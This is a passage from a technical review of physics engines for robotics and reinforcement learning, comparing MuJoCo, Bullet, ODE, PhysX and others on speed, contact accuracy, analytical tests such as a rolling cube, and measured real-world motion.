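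### Replies and later tests

None of the developers of Bullet, PhysX or Havok appears to have published a reply to the comparison. Erez and colleagues did get input from some developers beforehand. They thank Bullet's author, Erwin Coumans, and John Hsu, who worked on ODE for Gazebo, for "suggestions and criticism". They also had advice from Havok's engineers. The closest thing to a reply from NVIDIA is the forum answer to lowellm about Coriolis forces, which did not address the speed, consistency or grasp results.

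Erez and colleagues offered their code to anyone who asked, but no one appears to have published a rerun of the four systems with newer versions of the five engines. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (Körber, Lange and colleagues, 2021) is the closest later test. It covered MuJoCo, PyBullet and two simulators that use ODE (Gazebo and Webots), but not PhysX or Havok. Körber, Lange and colleagues had no ties to any of the developers.

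Their simulated robot arm used a three-fingered gripper to move and stack small cylinders for 279 seconds. They counted a run as valid only if the cylinders ended within 1 centimetre of their targets. They repeated the task with time steps from 1 to 64 milliseconds and found that the pace rose roughly in proportion to the step. The last column applies that rule to their workstation's results at 1 millisecond.

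| Simulator | Largest valid time step | Pace at 1 ms | Approximate pace at largest valid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webots (customised ODE) | 48 ms | 1.7 × real time | 82 × real time |
| MuJoCo | 3 ms | 2.8 × real time | 8 × real time |
| PyBullet | 7 ms | 0.8 × real time | 6 × real time |
| Gazebo | 1 ms | 4.4 × real time | 4 × real time |

This ranking is very different from the 2015 one. An engine based on ODE came first by a wide margin, and Bullet tolerated a larger time step than MuJoCo. ODE also came last when used through Gazebo, so the engine's name explains little about the result.

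Webots used ODE's exact contact solver by default, which Erez and colleagues could not get to run stably, while Gazebo used ODE's faster iterative solver. Gazebo also needed a different kind of finger controller, which Körber and colleagues had to tune by hand. The nine finger joints in Gazebo became unstable at time steps of 2 milliseconds or more. MuJoCo and PyBullet failed because of their contact calculations.

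PyBullet's result also shows that a simulation can fail at one time step and work at a longer one, which a single "largest time step" can hide. Its tower of cylinders collapsed at 4 milliseconds but stood at 7. If the time step had been doubled each time, as Erez and colleagues did, only 1, 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds would have been tested, and the limit would have been recorded as 2.

Expertise probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Körber and colleagues describe their results as typical of beginners and advanced users, and say that an expert could improve on them. They single out MuJoCo as an engine that benefits from careful configuration. Erez and colleagues knew MuJoCo as well as anyone but were ordinary users of the other engines. Their results are therefore more reliable evidence of how well MuJoCo can perform when experts use it than of the other engines' limits.

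Both studies found that MuJoCo was the slowest engine at simulating loose objects. When Körber and colleagues simulated 216 spheres dropping onto a floor, using a 1-millisecond step on their workstation, MuJoCo ran at 0.8 times real time, while the other engines they tested ran at 1.2 to 1.4 times.

Newer tests confirm how much the settings matter. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can that starts overlapping the basket around it and shoots out when the engine separates them. With Bullet's default contact settings, the can left at 0.26 and 1.02 metres per second. Raising the ERP to 0.8 increased those speeds to 2.63 and 10.22. In PhysX, the can's speed depended mainly on the setting that limits how fast the engine may push overlapping bodies apart.

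## Contact tests with a calculated answer

Erez and colleagues compared each engine with itself because nobody can calculate exactly how a falling humanoid should land. Simpler contact problems have answers that can be worked out on paper, such as how high a dropped ball should bounce or how hard a box must be pushed before it slides. Tests against these answers can catch an engine that gives consistent results from the wrong equations.

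*Predictable behavior during contact simulation* (Chung and Pollard, 2016) uses a rolling cube as a contact test with a calculated answer. SimBenchmark, by Hwangbo and Kang, has seven tests. Both cover MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE and DART but not PhysX or Havok, so the evidence on those two comes from older and newer work.

### Comparisons from 2006 to 2014

In a 2006 master's thesis, Seugling and Rölin ranked three engines on each of nine tests and added up the ranks. NovodeX, which later became PhysX, finished ahead of ODE and Newton Game Dynamics, an older engine unrelated to the robotics engine now called Newton. Boeing and Bräunl compared seven engines in 2007 and, according to Chung and Pollard, found that none was best at every task, though Bullet did best overall among the open-source engines.

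In *An Evaluation of Open Source Physics Engines for Use in Virtual Reality*, Hummel, Wolff and colleagues (2012) tested Bullet, PhysX, Havok, ODE and Newton Game Dynamics with mostly default settings. They were building a simulator to train astronauts in satellite repair, and its switches kept vibrating after someone flipped them.

One of the tests drops a tennis ball with a coefficient of restitution (e) of 0.636 from 2.54 metres. The ball leaves the floor at e times its impact speed, so each bounce should reach exactly e² times the previous height. The table gives the height of each bounce in metres.

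| Bounce | Calculated | ODE | Havok | PhysX | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 1.018 | 1.007 | 1.067 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.384 | 0.423 | 0.493 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.010 |

In Hummel and colleagues' measurements, every engine missed the right height by more than a centimetre on at least one bounce, although they write that all except Bullet came within a centimetre. ODE was the closest, and it fell 3 centimetres short on its second bounce. In PhysX and Havok, the fourth bounce was almost twice as high as it should have been. Both engines then put the ball to sleep, meaning they stopped simulating it to save time.

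Bullet did much better when the task was to drive a screw, built from simple rigid shapes, into a nut. ODE's screw jammed about halfway, and Havok's jumped out of the nut after 12% of its length. PhysX's moved so slowly that it ran out of time, probably because of heavy default damping. That damping may also explain why PhysX was so good at keeping a chain of rigidly joined spheres straight, while Bullet's chain sagged by more than 30 centimetres. Hummel and colleagues agreed with Boeing and Bräunl that no engine is best for every task, and named Newton Game Dynamics and PhysX as possible rivals to Bullet for their simulator. (Chung and Pollard's summary of the paper recommends ODE instead of PhysX, which is a mistake.)

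Peters and Hsu also got mixed results in 2014 when they compared the four engines available in Gazebo: ODE, Bullet, DART and Simbody, an engine from biomechanics. For a stack of boxes with very different inertias, ODE needed 0.4 seconds of computing per simulated second, while Simbody needed more than 100. But when an Atlas humanoid walked across flat ground under the same controller, its path looked similar in all four engines. They added that they could say little more without validation, since the paths could be similar and still be wrong.

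### A cube rolling downhill

Chung and Pollard wanted a contact problem that had a known answer but still involved repeated impacts. They chose a 1-kilogram cube with 1-metre sides that rolls down a slope, tipping over one bottom edge after another.

On flat ground, the cube's centre starts 0.5 metres up. To tip over, the cube has to lift its centre directly above the edge, where its height is half the diagonal of a face, or 0.707 metres. Its moment of inertia about the edge is (2/3)·m·a², where m is the mass and a the side. The rotation must supply enough energy for the climb:

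½·(2/3)·m·a²·ω² > m·g·(0.707 − 0.5)·a

This gives a threshold of ω = 2.4688 radians per second. On a slope of angle s, the cube already leans downhill and its centre has less far to climb, so the threshold falls:

ω(min)² = 3·g·0.707·(1 − cos(45° − s))/a

At 20 degrees, the threshold is only 1.40 radians per second.

Once over the top, the cube falls onto its next face. From one resting position to the next, its centre drops by a·sin s, and the lost height becomes speed:

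ω(before)² = ω(start)² + 3·g·sin s/a

Then the leading edge hits the ground. The impact force passes through that edge, so it has no leverage about it, and the cube's angular momentum about the edge stays the same. Just before the impact, the centre is moving straight towards the new edge, so its motion contributes nothing to that angular momentum. Only the cube's spin about its own centre counts, and the moment of inertia for that spin is m·a²/6. After the impact, the whole cube turns about the new edge, with a moment of inertia of (2/3)·m·a², four times as large. Therefore

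ω(after) = ω(before)/4.

If the edge neither slips nor bounces, each impact leaves a quarter of the angular speed and a sixteenth of the kinetic energy.

Chung and Pollard started the cube at 2.4688 radians per second on slopes from 0 to 30 degrees, in steps of 1 degree. At that speed, the cube should just fail to tip on flat ground. The formulas predict one roll on slopes from 1 to 25 degrees and two rolls at 26 and 27 degrees. At 28 degrees and above, each fall restores enough speed for another roll, so the cube should never stop.

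### Fitting the engines to the answer

Chung and Pollard used a modified version of the software from the 2015 comparison. They set the time step to 1 millisecond and the bounciness to zero in every engine. They then tested every combination in a grid of other settings, such as friction, solver iterations, ERP and CFM, on all 31 slopes.

Chung and Pollard first chose the settings that came closest to the calculated number of rolls. In some engines, these settings made the cube wobble wildly, so they also scored how far its axis of rotation strayed from its original direction, which should never change on an even slope. They gave both measures equal weight.

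Bullet's multibody mode, which uses joint coordinates, matched the number of rolls best but wobbled. MuJoCo with RK4 had the steadiest axis, and MuJoCo with Euler had the best combined score. The next table shows each engine's largest average axis deviation under any settings in the search. The last column gives the number of possible combinations of the candidate values.

| Engine | Largest average deviation | Combinations in the grid |
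|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (RK4) | 0.35° | 972 |
| MuJoCo (Euler) | 1.2° | 972 |
| DART | 4.6° | 3 |
| ODE | 25.5° | 1,500 |
| Bullet (multibody) | 45.0° | 375 |
| Bullet | 64.5° | 1,500 |

MuJoCo was impressively steady, but the engines were not tested over equally demanding ranges of settings. Chung and Pollard tried values from 0 to 1 for ERP and CFM, while most of MuJoCo's settings stayed fairly close to their defaults. DART's interface let them vary only the friction coefficient, so its worst case comes from three values. The table is better evidence that a user can easily ruin a simulation in Bullet or ODE than that MuJoCo is about 70 times as steady as ODE.

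Changing the solver within a single engine also made a large difference. With the same settings, plain projected Gauss-Seidel matched the rolls better and produced much less wobble than Bullet's default sequential impulse solver, which Bullet's documentation described as an optimised form of the same method. When Bullet used a Dantzig solver, an exact method for LCPs, its results closely resembled those of DART, which also uses one. Bullet and DART describe bodies in different coordinates, so the solver seems to have mattered more than the coordinates for this cube.

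Some errors remained after tuning. A steeper slope should never produce fewer rolls, but at 26 degrees Bullet's cube lost most of its speed in the first impact and rolled fewer times than on a gentler slope. The correct answer is one roll on every slope from 1 to 25 degrees, so Bullet must also have rolled the cube too many times on at least one of those slopes.

At 21 degrees, ODE's cube rolled twice instead of once. It should have hit the ground rotating at 4.08 radians per second and continued at 1.02, which is too slow for a second roll because that requires 1.34. If the rest of the motion was accurate, the cube kept at least a third of its speed after the impact instead of a quarter.

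MuJoCo with RK4 was the only engine in which the cube tipped over on flat ground. If Chung and Pollard entered the starting speed as they printed it, it was so close to the threshold that an energy error of about 0.003% would have been enough to tip the cube. Of these three errors, ODE's at 21 degrees required by far the largest departure from the calculated motion.

### Accuracy and predictability

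Chung and Pollard then tested the tuned engines on a problem without a calculated answer. The cube stood on flat ground while a horizontal force pushed the centre of its top face for a tenth of a second. They varied the strength and direction of the push and recorded which face ended up on top.

A push of just under 20 newtons at right angles to a side should tip the cube once, and stronger pushes should roll it further. A map of the results should therefore have clear bands that repeat every 90 degrees, because the cube's four sides are identical. Below about 50 newtons, all the engines produced roughly this pattern. Harder pushes sent the cube into the air, and the bands broke up into smaller patches.

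ODE produced the most regular map and DART's was nearly as regular, although neither engine had matched the slope test well. Bullet's map was the least regular. After a 32-newton push in one direction, its cube came to rest balanced on an edge. Bullet's multibody mode did better but sometimes tipped the cube over the wrong edge when the push was diagonal.

MuJoCo did poorly because of the settings that had suited it on the slopes. The search had given its contacts a damping ratio of 0.5, half of the critical damping that just stops a spring from oscillating. In an idealised contact that can push but not pull, a body rebounds at about 30% of its impact speed with a ratio of 0.5, compared with 14% at critical damping. The extra bounce probably helped the cube keep enough speed to roll the right number of times downhill, even though the calculation assumes no bounce. In the push test, it made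 the cube's landings erratic. When Chung and Pollard raised the damping ratio to 1 in MuJoCo with RK4, the map became much more regular and the axis steadier, but fewer slopes had the right number of rolls.

This trade-off between accuracy and predictability appeared many times during tuning, partly because the two tests require different behavior. To match the rolls, the cube must have the right amount of energy after each impact, and a little bounce can compensate for contacts that absorb too much. A regular map requires the cube to settle quickly, before small differences can grow, so an engine that stopped every cube after one roll would produce a perfectly regular map despite being useless.

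Irregularity in the map can be correct, because a real cube tumbling through the air can also land differently after a tiny change in the push. The map's symmetry is a stricter test. Turning the push by 90 degrees should change only which side comes up, but Bullet's map was visibly asymmetric between 40 and 56 newtons.

Predictability matters for training robots because many learning algorithms improve a policy through small adjustments, and they progress slowly when those adjustments have erratic effects. A policy could therefore learn quickly in a predictable but inaccurate engine and still learn the wrong motion.

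### Sliding and bouncing in SimBenchmark

SimBenchmark covers a wider range of tasks than the rolling cube, from a single bouncing ball to groups of standing robots. Hwangbo and Kang wrote RaiSim, one of the engines tested, and say so on the results page. RaiSim was unreleased at the time, so people outside their laboratory could not repeat the RaiSim tests.

They rated each engine by its accuracy at a given speed, or by speed alone in the test of standing robots. The table shows how many plus signs they gave each engine, where more is better within a row.

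| Test | RaiSim | Bullet | ODE | MuJoCo | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding box | 2 | 3 | Failed | 1 | Failed |
| Elastic bounce | 4 | 2 | 3 | Excluded | 1 |
| 666 balls, overlap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 666 balls, energy | 4 | 2 | 3 | Excluded | 1 |
| ANYmal, standing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| ANYmal, momentum | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 (RK4), 2 (Euler) | 1 |
| ANYmal, energy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 (RK4), 3 (Euler) | 1 |

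RaiSim came first in four of the seven tests. The sliding box, which Bullet won, has the clearest calculated answer. In SimBenchmark's *Rolling test*, a 10-kilogram box carries 25 balls of 1 kilogram each, and a force of 150 newtons pushes the box diagonally across the floor. With a total mass of 35 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the floor can resist with at most

0.4 × 35 × 9.81 = 137 newtons.

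The box should therefore slide. If the balls are solid and roll on top without slipping, the box should accelerate at about 0.74 metres per second squared. In ODE and DART, it did not move.

The reason is a common simplification of friction. Under Coulomb's law, the total sideways force at a contact cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ times the pressing force N:

√(fx² + fy²) ≤ μ·N

The permitted forces form a cone. To turn friction into a linear problem, an engine can replace the cone with a pyramid that limits each direction separately:

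|fx| ≤ μ·N and |fy| ≤ μ·N

A diagonal push of 150 newtons has a component of 106 newtons along each of the x and y axes. Both components are below the limit of 137 newtons, so the pyramid allows friction to cancel the push. Along a diagonal, friction can reach 194 newtons, 41% more than it should. When Hwangbo and Kang pushed with the same force along the y axis, the box moved in both engines.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, lists Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART as engines that use a friction pyramid. Bullet's sliding was very accurate in this test, however, so version 2.88 must have either limited the combined friction force or aligned its pyramid with the direction of motion. PhysX was not tested. The survey's description is a reason to try the diagonal push on it, but doesn't prove that it would fail.

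The box slid in MuJoCo too, but it jittered, and the jitter grew with the time step. Hwangbo and Kang attribute the jitter to the soft contact model, in which the box and balls vibrate slightly on their supporting surfaces.

In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, collisions were perfectly elastic, so the total energy should have stayed constant. It slowly rose in the engines tested because of errors in the contact impulses. Faster settings were less accurate. MuJoCo is missing from both elastic tests because it lets users set the stiffness and damping of a contact but not a coefficient of restitution.

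Hwangbo and Kang simulated 666 balls in SimBenchmark's *666 test* and measured how deeply they overlapped. Some overlap is hard to avoid with finite time steps. A ball falling at 3 metres per second moves 3 millimetres in a 1-millisecond step, so it can sink almost that far into the floor before the engine detects contact. A solver that only stops the ball from moving further in leaves it there, and small errors in later steps can push it deeper. This build-up of overlap, called position drift, was severe in Bullet.

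Bullet can correct overlap with its error reduction parameter (ERP), but Hwangbo and Kang set this to zero to judge the solver alone. Bullet's default in 2016 was 0.2, according to Chung and Pollard. The test therefore shows a weakness in Bullet's contact solver, but not how much overlap an ordinary user would see. In MuJoCo, the balls bounced, and Hwangbo and Kang could not control how.

### A four-legged robot in SimBenchmark

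The remaining tests use the ANYmal robot, which has 18 degrees of freedom, six for its body and 12 for its leg joints. In SimBenchmark's *ANYmal PD control test*, 1 to 225 robots stand on flat ground while PD controllers hold their joints in position. RaiSim was the fastest, followed by MuJoCo. ODE was by far the slowest because it uses Cartesian coordinates, which represent each robot's 18 degrees of freedom with 78 coordinates and 60 joint constraints.

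Bullet could not keep more than 25 robots standing, which Hwangbo and Kang attribute to inaccurate contact forces. Bullet's iterative solver makes a limited number of passes, so adding robots may have left larger errors in the forces at each foot.

MuJoCo's robots stood, but their feet crept without the setting that suppresses slip. This creep comes from how soft contact handles friction. When a foot presses into the floor, the engine can measure the overlap and push back harder as it deepens. But it doesn't store where the foot first touched down, so sideways resistance depends on speed, as in a damper. A constant sideways load therefore makes the foot creep at a constant speed, even when the load is well below the limit at which a real foot would slip.

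This creep would hardly show in Chung and Pollard's cube test, because each edge of the cube stays on the ground only briefly. When a robot stands or a hand holds a tool, the same contacts last for many seconds and the creep adds up.

### Energy and momentum compared with 2015

SimBenchmark's energy and momentum tests are similar enough to those of Erez and colleagues to compare, although the robots, engine versions and scoring differ. Neither test requires a calculated path. In SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test*, the robot falls freely with its motors, damping, joint limits and contacts switched off, so the kinetic energy it gains must equal the potential energy it loses.

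MuJoCo with RK4 was far more accurate than every engine that used a form of Euler integration, as in 2015. RaiSim came second with a midpoint version of Euler and took about a tenth of the computing time. The agreement with the 2015 result is fairly strong evidence, because Hwangbo and Kang had no reason to favour MuJoCo and integration theory predicts the same result for smooth motion.

The momentum results also agree. ODE came first in SimBenchmark's *ANYmal momentum test*, and MuJoCo with RK4 came second. Hwangbo and Kang attribute ODE's result to its Cartesian coordinates, in which joint forces cancel out of the total momentum. Unlike the 2015 version, this test included frictionless collisions between bodies, and ODE still had the advantage.

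Bullet provides a rough check on that explanation because its coordinates changed between the two studies. In 2015, it used Cartesian coordinates and conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo. In SimBenchmark, it used joint coordinates and rated no higher than MuJoCo with Euler. Other parts of Bullet had also changed, but the loss of its advantage is what we would expect if the explanation is correct.

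The engines that did best on conservation tests did not always handle contact well. MuJoCo with RK4 conserved energy best during the fall, but MuJoCo had the lowest rating of the engines that could slide the box. ODE conserved momentum best but could not move the box at all.

### Newer tests and PhysX

No one appears to have run the rolling cube or SimBenchmark's tasks in PhysX. The nearest recent equivalent is a geometric check in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, which finds why the can shot out of its basket. Robot-learning researchers had noticed such ejections in RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks that runs on PhysX 5.3.1. In one run, the 10-gram can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step without the robot touching it, gaining 2.4 joules that had no physical source.

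Across 99 ejections, PhysX typically reported that the can was 21.5 millimetres deep in the basket wall. In the 35 cases the researchers traced, the two colliding pieces were actually typically 15 millimetres apart.

To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX builds small triangles from their corner points and discards any triangle that is too thin to have a reliable area. Version 5.3.1 drew that line with the test

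|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ (with lengths in metres),

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle. This rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, including perfectly good ones from the small pieces that make up a thin wall. PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶, which lowers the limit to about 0.06 square millimetres. The researchers fed 20 of the recorded positions to the distance routine outside the simulator. The old threshold produced a false contact every time, and the new one never did. Four genuine contacts kept their correct depth.

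The false overlap can produce high speeds because PhysX removes it so quickly. Clearing 21.5 millimetres in one 4-millisecond step requires 5.4 metres per second, close to the typical jump in speed of 4.4 metres per second that the researchers recorded. They also placed the can in its basket at 300 slightly different positions, without a robot, and counted how often it flew out at 1 metre per second or more and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

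| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out | Typical exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

More iterations made the can fly out faster because the solver carried out a mistaken correction more completely. MuJoCo's soft contact spread the same correction over about 39 milliseconds, which did much less harm. This result depends partly on MuJoCo's default setting, since stiffening the contact raised the share of ejected cans from 5% to 42%.

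The smaller threshold also changed the scores of trained policies. On five tasks that involve placing or stacking objects, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts with the repaired engine and 89 with the original. The repair does not cover every version of PhysX. The researchers found other false contacts when the engine ran on graphics processors and have not yet found their cause.

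*GAUGE* (2026) includes a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls. When one ball strikes the row, one ball should fly off the far end and the rest should hang almost still. Conservation of momentum and energy doesn't guarantee this. With three equal balls and an incoming speed of 1, final speeds of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both laws, but so do −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The real outcome depends on the shock passing from ball to ball, and an engine that solves all the contacts at once can divide the motion differently. In both Isaac Sim, which runs on PhysX, and the simulator Newton, the balls never paused when they should have. Isaac Sim scored 0.20 and Newton 0.26 on a normalised measure of momentum transfer, where 1 appears to represent a real cradle.

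Most recent tests of MuJoCo come from people presenting a rival method. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) simulates a small sphere pushing into a 0.8-kilogram block at an angle, which starts to lift the block off the ground. In MuJoCo, the block repeatedly sank into the floor and came out with more kinetic energy than the push could have supplied. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a test in which a falling Atlas robot sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above it in Dojo, a hard-contact engine.

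Both results fit the known behaviour of soft contact, but Chung and Pollard's search is a reason not to generalise from a single configuration, because changing one damping value was enough to turn MuJoCo from erratic to regular in the push test. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) is more careful about configuration. It compares MuJoCo with two particle-based methods on problems with analytical solutions, and uses the MuJoCo configuration that performed best, with a true friction cone instead of a pyramid.

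## Simulated motion compared with measured motion

An engine can match a formula exactly and still get real motion wrong, because the formula also rests on assumptions. The calculation for the rolling cube assumes perfectly rigid edges that never slip or bounce, but a wooden cube on a wooden ramp slips and bounces a little.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists modelling, parameters and numerical integration as separate sources of error in simulated motion. The consistency error measures only integration error. Comparing an engine's output with a calculated answer also exposes some modelling faults, such as the friction pyramid, but the calculation assumes an idealised law. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and their friction changes with sliding speed. Testing an engine against these effects requires a recording of real objects. But this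 comparison tests the model, parameters and integration together, so it can be hard to tell which one caused an error.

### A robot arm under motion capture

*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compares the motion of a Kinova Mico2, a small arm with six joints, with simulations of it in MuJoCo, PyBullet and V-Rep. V-Rep is a robot simulator that lets users choose among several engines. Twenty-four cameras tracked markers on the real arm's wrist 100 times per second, to within a millimetre. The researchers sent the same movements to the simulators and ran everything 20 times. They kept most settings at their defaults to see what someone without expert knowledge would get.

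In one task, a single joint turned by 100 degrees. In another, two joints swung back and forth for 20 seconds. In the third, the arm pushed a 7.5-centimetre plastic cube along a table. The table below gives the distance in metres between the real and simulated wrist, summed over all time steps. These sums rank the engines within each task but don't give their average distance from the real arm.

| Engine | One joint | Two joints | Pushing the cube |
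|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | 18.4 | 7.0 | 20.1 |
| Newton Game Dynamics (V-Rep) | 18.8 | 5.6 | 21.1 |
| Vortex (V-Rep) | 18.9 | 5.7 | 21.1 |
| MuJoCo | 24.2 | 49.4 | 23.5 |
| Bullet 2.83 (V-Rep) | 26.7 | 80.0 | 25.2 |
| Bullet 2.78 (V-Rep) | 27.4 | 81.2 | 25.0 |
| ODE (V-Rep) | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

ODE's simulation became unstable, apparently because parts of the arm model collided with each other, and changing the settings did not help. Bullet's total error was almost three times as large in V-Rep as in PyBullet. The two simulators used different versions of Bullet and different time steps, 50 milliseconds in V-Rep and 10 milliseconds in PyBullet. An engine's rank in this table therefore depends partly on the simulator it runs in.

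MuJoCo did badly with two joints because its arm fell behind when it had to lift against gravity. This is what a weak velocity motor would do. Such a motor applies a torque of

τ = k·(v_target − v),

where k is a gain chosen by the user. To carry a load with a gravity torque τ_g, the joint has to move slower than its target by τ_g/k. With a load of 5 newton-metres and a gain of 50, the joint rises 0.1 radians per second too slowly. Collins and colleagues set MuJoCo's gain themselves, so a higher value might have removed much of this error.

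The ranking changed again for the motion of the cube. The real cube slid 9.8 centimetres and turned by less than 1 degree. Bullet 2.83 came closest to that distance, moving the cube 8.7 centimetres, and MuJoCo moved it 11.4, but both tipped it onto its side. The engines that kept it upright moved it less than 1.4 centimetres. PyBullet had the lowest wrist error but failed the task completely, because its gripper passed over the cube without touching it.

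A cube can tip in an engine with a perfect contact model if the friction or the gripper's height is wrong. A slow push at height z tips a cube with sides of length a when the coefficient of friction with the table exceeds a/(2z), which is 0.75 for this cube and a push 5 centimetres up. Collins and colleagues used default friction values, so the tipping may not have come from an error in the contact model.

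### Ten recorded tasks, before and after tuning

Collins, McVicar and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset*, followed this up with ten tasks, which the real arm performed 20 times each. Two involved only arm movement. In the other eight, the arm pushed or rolled a plastic or wooden cube, cylinder, cone or cuboid. The researchers tested PyBullet and five engines in V-Rep, but not MuJoCo.

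ODE ran successfully this time and came closest to the objects' final positions and orientations. Its average position error was still roughly 34 times the normal spread of the real results. Height may account for part of that, because it barely varies for an object lying on a table, so even a tiny error is large relative to the spread. ODE came first even though it and the other V-Rep engines missed the cylinder altogether.

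PyBullet scored over 31,000 on the same scale, mainly because of the cylinder, yet it had the most accurate rolling time. Its cylinder moved for 76 seconds, and the real ones rolled for 64 to 68. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (Collins, Brown and colleagues, 2020) later reported errors of 491 and 503 metres for PyBullet's two cylinder tasks with default settings. A falling object covers about 490 metres in ten seconds, so the cylinder probably rolled off the simulated table and kept falling. If that also happened in 2019, the rolling time may seem accurate only because the cylinder was still moving when the run ended.

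The 2020 paper is mainly about how much tuning can reduce the error. Collins and colleagues used an evolutionary search to adjust 31 settings that all the engines shared, including the time step, masses, friction and joint speed limits. The error is the average distance between the real and simulated wrist positions plus, for tasks with an object, the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions. The table gives the lowest error among the engines, in metres.

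| Task | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arm movement | 0.144 (Newton Game Dynamics) | 0.097 (Newton Game Dynamics) |
| Complex arm movement | 0.115 (Newton Game Dynamics) | 0.098 (Newton Game Dynamics) |
| Plastic cube | 0.176 (PyBullet) | 0.050 (Bullet 2.78) |
| Wooden cube | 0.167 (ODE) | 0.063 (Bullet 2.83) |
| Plastic cylinder | 0.291 (ODE) | 0.051 (PyBullet) |
| Wooden cylinder | 0.597 (ODE) | 0.055 (PyBullet) |
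| Plastic cone | 0.178 (PyBullet) | 0.055 (Bullet 2.78) |
| Wooden cone | 0.213 (PyBullet) | 0.044 (PyBullet) |
| Plastic cuboid | 0.117 (ODE) | 0.052 (ODE) |
| Wooden cuboid | 0.107 (ODE) | 0.050 (ODE) |
| Sum, same settings for all ten | 2.30 (ODE) | 1.74 (ODE) |

Tuning removed 91% of the error for the wooden cylinder but only 14% for the complex arm movement. The arm touched nothing in that task, so contact cannot have caused the remaining error. The motors and their controllers are more likely causes.

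In the last row, the errors from the ten separately tuned results add up to 0.62 metres, while the best single group of settings left a total error of 1.74 metres. The search for shared settings was harder and had a one-week time limit, which may account for some of the gap. But the friction of a wooden cube doesn't change when the robot moves on to a cone, so if the best settings change from task to task, they are probably compensating for another error in the simulation. The tuned errors are also probably too low, because Collins and colleagues measured them on the same recordings they used for tuning.

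### A cube thrown 550 times

An impact tests an engine more severely than a slow push does. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) used 550 recordings of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube thrown onto a wooden table. The recordings came from *ContactNets* (2020), which tracked the cube with three cameras at 148 frames per second. The cube's corners were covered with a thin, slippery gel to make the contacts more regular, so a bare cube might be harder to simulate.

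Acosta and colleagues simulated each throw in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, starting from the recorded position and velocity. For each engine, they used an automatic search to find the single set of friction, stiffness and damping values that gave the lowest average error across all throws.

| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Fitted friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
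| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These are the errors after fitting. Acosta and colleagues give no table of errors with default settings, so how much fitting reduced them is unknown. They also varied the fitted values to see how much each mattered. Stiffness made little difference above a certain level, but MuJoCo and Bullet needed enough damping, and all three engines were sensitive to friction.

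The rotation errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 degrees or more. In most throws, Drake and Bullet matched the cube's motion well, but the simulated cube bounced less than the real one and occasionally slid to a stop where the real one hopped onto another face. The fit covered only friction, stiffness and damping. It left out Bullet's bounciness setting, so some of Bullet's missing bounce might come from a wrong value for that setting.

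MuJoCo's cube bounced more but sank further into the table. Its contacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces, and lost energy more slowly. Acosta and colleagues could correct this for a single throw by adjusting the damping, but no change improved the average over all throws. This makes a fault in the contact model a more likely cause than it would be if one good setting removed the error.

For some throws, none of the three engines closely matched the measured motion. Many of these throws involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction, but Acosta and colleagues found no property that cleanly separated them from the rest. Impacts amplify small differences in the starting state, so some of the error may come from inaccuracies in measuring it.

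The length of a comparison matters for the same reason. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) uses the same recordings to fit MuJoCo, but predicts only four steps, or 27 milliseconds, at a time. An engine could do well on that test and still simulate the cube coming to rest on the wrong face.

### A two-legged robot landing from a jump

Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. They left out Bullet because it had no built-in way to model armature, which strongly affects how Cassie moves. They applied the motor torques measured on the real robot and compared only the 50 milliseconds around each impact, so that errors in the robot model would have little time to build up.

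MuJoCo was more accurate this time, with a weighted error of 30 against Drake's 38. The models differed, though, because MuJoCo's included the rods that close the loops in Cassie's legs, while Drake's replaced some of them with a stiff spring. Both engines closely reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis, even in the middle of the impact.

Neither engine accurately simulated Cassie landing on the backs of its feet. The real robot twisted slightly, but the simulated one twisted much more, whatever the contact settings. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the simulated robot twisted more because both engines represent a foot's contact as separate points. Unlike a real patch of rubber, a single point cannot resist twisting about the vertical.

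### Recent tests of MuJoCo, PhysX and Newton

Acosta and colleagues considered Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX, but left it out. They describe its accuracy on the cube throws as "quite poor" without giving a number, and users could not adjust the softness of its contacts at the time. Direct measurements of PhysX have appeared only recently.

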